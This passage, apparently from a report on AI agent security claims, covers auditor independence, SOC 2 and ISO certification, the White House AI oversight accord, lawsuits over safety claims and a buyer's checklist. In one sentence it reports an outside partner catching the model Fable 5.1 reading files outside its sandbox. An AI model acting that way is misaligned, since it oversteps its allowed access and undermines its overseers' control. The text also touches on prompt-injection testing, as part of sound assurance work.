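People who helped design a control will find it hard to call it inadequate. The professional standard for SOC 2 examinations therefore requires accountants to be independent "in both fact and appearance", as DeepDelver notes, and forbids them to take on management's responsibilities. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars them from consulting on those systems. A certifier that has carried out a company's internal audits must wait at least two years before certifying that company.

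Compliance platforms make it harder to tell whether an auditor is independent. The platform sells preparation and the audit firm sells the opinion, but the platform may also send the firm hundreds of customers. An auditor who fails too many of them may lose far more than one fee if the platform stops sending customers. For this reason, LiteLLM was sensible to choose its own auditor after March, and buyers can ask any seller how it found its auditor. AIUC-1 raises a related worry because AIUC helps prepare the agents it tests.

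#### Accreditation and peer review

Accounting firms are licensed by state boards and have no exact equivalent of the accreditation that ISO/IEC certifiers get. Firms that do this kind of work must normally undergo peer review every three years, in which another accounting firm reviews a selection of their past engagements and gives a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. If the firm under review issues SOC 2 reports, the selection must include at least one SOC 2 engagement.

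Peer review could catch an auditor who signs identical reports, since the reviewer reads the working papers as well as the reports. However, the review can come up to three years late, and the firm under review chooses and pays its reviewer. A new audit firm may sign hundreds of reports before its first review. Accreditation can also mislead readers, because a certifier may hold it for one standard and advertise it next to another.

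#### Payment and freedom to report bad results

The company being assessed nearly always pays for the assessment, so a rule against that would end most assessments. Disclosure is more practical. A report could state who paid, who introduced the client and whether the assessor sells the client anything else. It could also state the fee, so that a buyer could compare it with the work described, though few sellers would want to publish it.

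Disclosure doesn't help if the contract lets the client hide or soften a bad result. An accountant can issue a "qualified" opinion, meaning the controls held except in certain respects, or an "adverse" one, meaning they did not. The client can't edit the opinion but can decline to show it to anyone. A contract for an independent security review might let the client decide whether to publish the report but allow the reviewers to correct a misleading public description of it. Under such a contract, the refund agent's reviewers could have objected to the claim "All five findings addressed", because two weaknesses remained.

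### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which some of the largest AI companies committed to independent oversight. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, developers are to watch for risks, set up controls against them and have outside assessors check that the controls work. Internal teams are to deal with the risks that emerge, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

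Avani Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and audits agents against AIUC-1. She welcomes the accord but criticises it for asking for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. In one of her examples, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, and customers take the report as approval of the whole system.

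Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and an independent check on the quality of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited assessments of this kind, as the article discloses, and strict qualifications would bring it business and exclude some competitors. She also praises the combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering, which an authorised AIUC-1 auditor can expect to gain from.

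Her criticism is still right. Delve used the word "independent" in its denial in the LiteLLM case, so readers can't rely on the word alone. Nothing Desai describes in the accord would stop a developer from hiring a reviewer that had helped design its controls.

The remedy is more debatable, because if "qualified" came to mean "accredited", the requirement could exclude small research groups and individual attackers, who often find weaknesses that auditors miss. Accreditation would have done little to help the outside partner that caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox. Desai accepts part of this point, writing that assessments need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. She also worries that expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers.

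A rule about assessors' conduct might work better than one about their credentials. The companies could agree that every assessor must publish the scope and method of its review, who paid for it, and any other business it does with the developer, and must be free to report bad results. A two-person firm could meet those conditions as easily as a large one. Readers would still have to judge an assessor's competence, but they could use the published information to do so.

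### What a seller may claim

Some common claims, most often "SOC 2 certified", break the rules of the scheme they refer to. A SOC 2 examination produces an opinion, not a certificate. The AICPA lets companies display a SOC logo for 12 months after the date of their report, but the logo does not mean that the AICPA has approved them. An accurate claim would be "An independent accounting firm examined our security controls for January to June 2026 and issued a SOC 2 Type II report", ideally naming the firm and the kind of opinion.

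ISO does not certify anyone and does not let certified companies use its logo. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars certificate holders from putting the certification body's mark on a product or using it in a way that suggests the product conforms. A company can therefore write that its management system has ISO/IEC 27001 certification from a named body, but not that its mail agent does. Certifiers are supposed to act on misuse, but they may not notice it, and they may be reluctant to penalize a paying client.

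The law gives certification marks some protection. In the United States, the owner of a registered certification mark must control its use and may not make or sell the goods it certifies. An owner that breaks either rule can lose the registration. A developer therefore can't properly register a "Certified Safe Agent" certification mark and use it on its own agent. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits displaying a quality mark without authorisation, though it protects consumers and not business buyers.

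### Lawsuits over security and safety claims

A false claim can cost a seller money even if no attack takes place. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle US government allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses and had falsely said the software met ISO and NIST cybersecurity standards. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in. The settlement did not establish that Illumina was liable.

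Certifiers can be at fault as well. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and said it checked every holder each year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that it skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle in 2014. The settlement came to less than $200 per alleged missed check, which may well be less than the checks would have cost.

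A company's statements about its security can matter more in court than the security failure itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023, after attackers had hidden malware in its updates. In 2024, a judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about a security statement on the company's website proceed. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

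Oregon and Virginia have brought similar arguments against an AI developer. On 23 November 2026, they announced separate, coordinated suits over the chatbot Grok against SpaceX, its social media business X Corp. and the companies that used to be xAI, which developed Grok. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) reports the states' allegation that the companies assured users that Grok was safe and its safeguards worked, while it was producing sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. The courts have not ruled on these allegations.

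Virginia's suit has a single count, based on misrepresentation and concealment. Oregon also challenges how the companies designed the product. Virginia's approach may worry sellers of agents more, because it lets a state focus on the difference between what a company said and what it knew. A developer that advertises "robust protection against prompt injection" while its own test records show frequent successful attacks would have created such evidence itself.

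IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certifications, so a seller may not be able to blame the supplier of a worthless certificate. A company that publishes a ready-made list of security measures is itself making the claim to its customers, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

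### Checking a claim

A buyer can check most claims without technical knowledge. The steps are in this order because if a claim fails an early one, there is often no point in checking the rest.

1. **Name the kind of claim.** Ask the seller whether "certified" or "audited" refers to its own tests, an independent review, an accountant's opinion or a certificate. If the seller can't say, treat the claim as advertising.
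2. **Get the document and confirm that it is real.** Look up a certificate with the body that issued it. For a SOC 2 report, contact the accounting firm through details you found yourself, not through a link on the seller's page.
3. **Check the assessor.** Look for a current licence, or accreditation for this particular standard, and ask for the latest peer review. Ask who chose the assessor, who paid and who helped the seller to prepare.
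4. **Compare the scope with what you are buying.** The document should cover the agent itself, with its model, tools and permissions, and should list what it leaves out.
5. **Check the dates and versions.** Find out when someone last tested the agent and what the seller has changed since then.
6. **Read the result.** Look for a qualified opinion, exceptions and open findings. For each serious finding, ask for the retest, including the version and the tester's name, or for the waiver and its end date.
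7. **Write down what the evidence supports.** Put it in one sentence with the version and date, and ask the seller to include that sentence in the contract. A seller who refuses to sign what its website implies has told you something useful.

If a seller won't share a document even under a confidentiality agreement, the buyer has to rely on the seller's claims about it. That may be enough for an agent that drafts holiday messages, but it is hardly enough for one that can issue refunds.

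A buyer following these steps would have questioned LiteLLM's March claim at the first step, since nobody can be SOC 2 "certified", and had a more serious question at the third, when asking who had found the auditor. The sixth step matters for a newer claim. After the October attack, LiteLLM announced that Trail of Bits had reviewed its code under Patch the Planet and that the fixes would follow over three to four weeks. "Reviewed by Trail of Bits" was therefore true before the weaknesses were fixed. A buyer should ask which release contains the fixes and who retested them.
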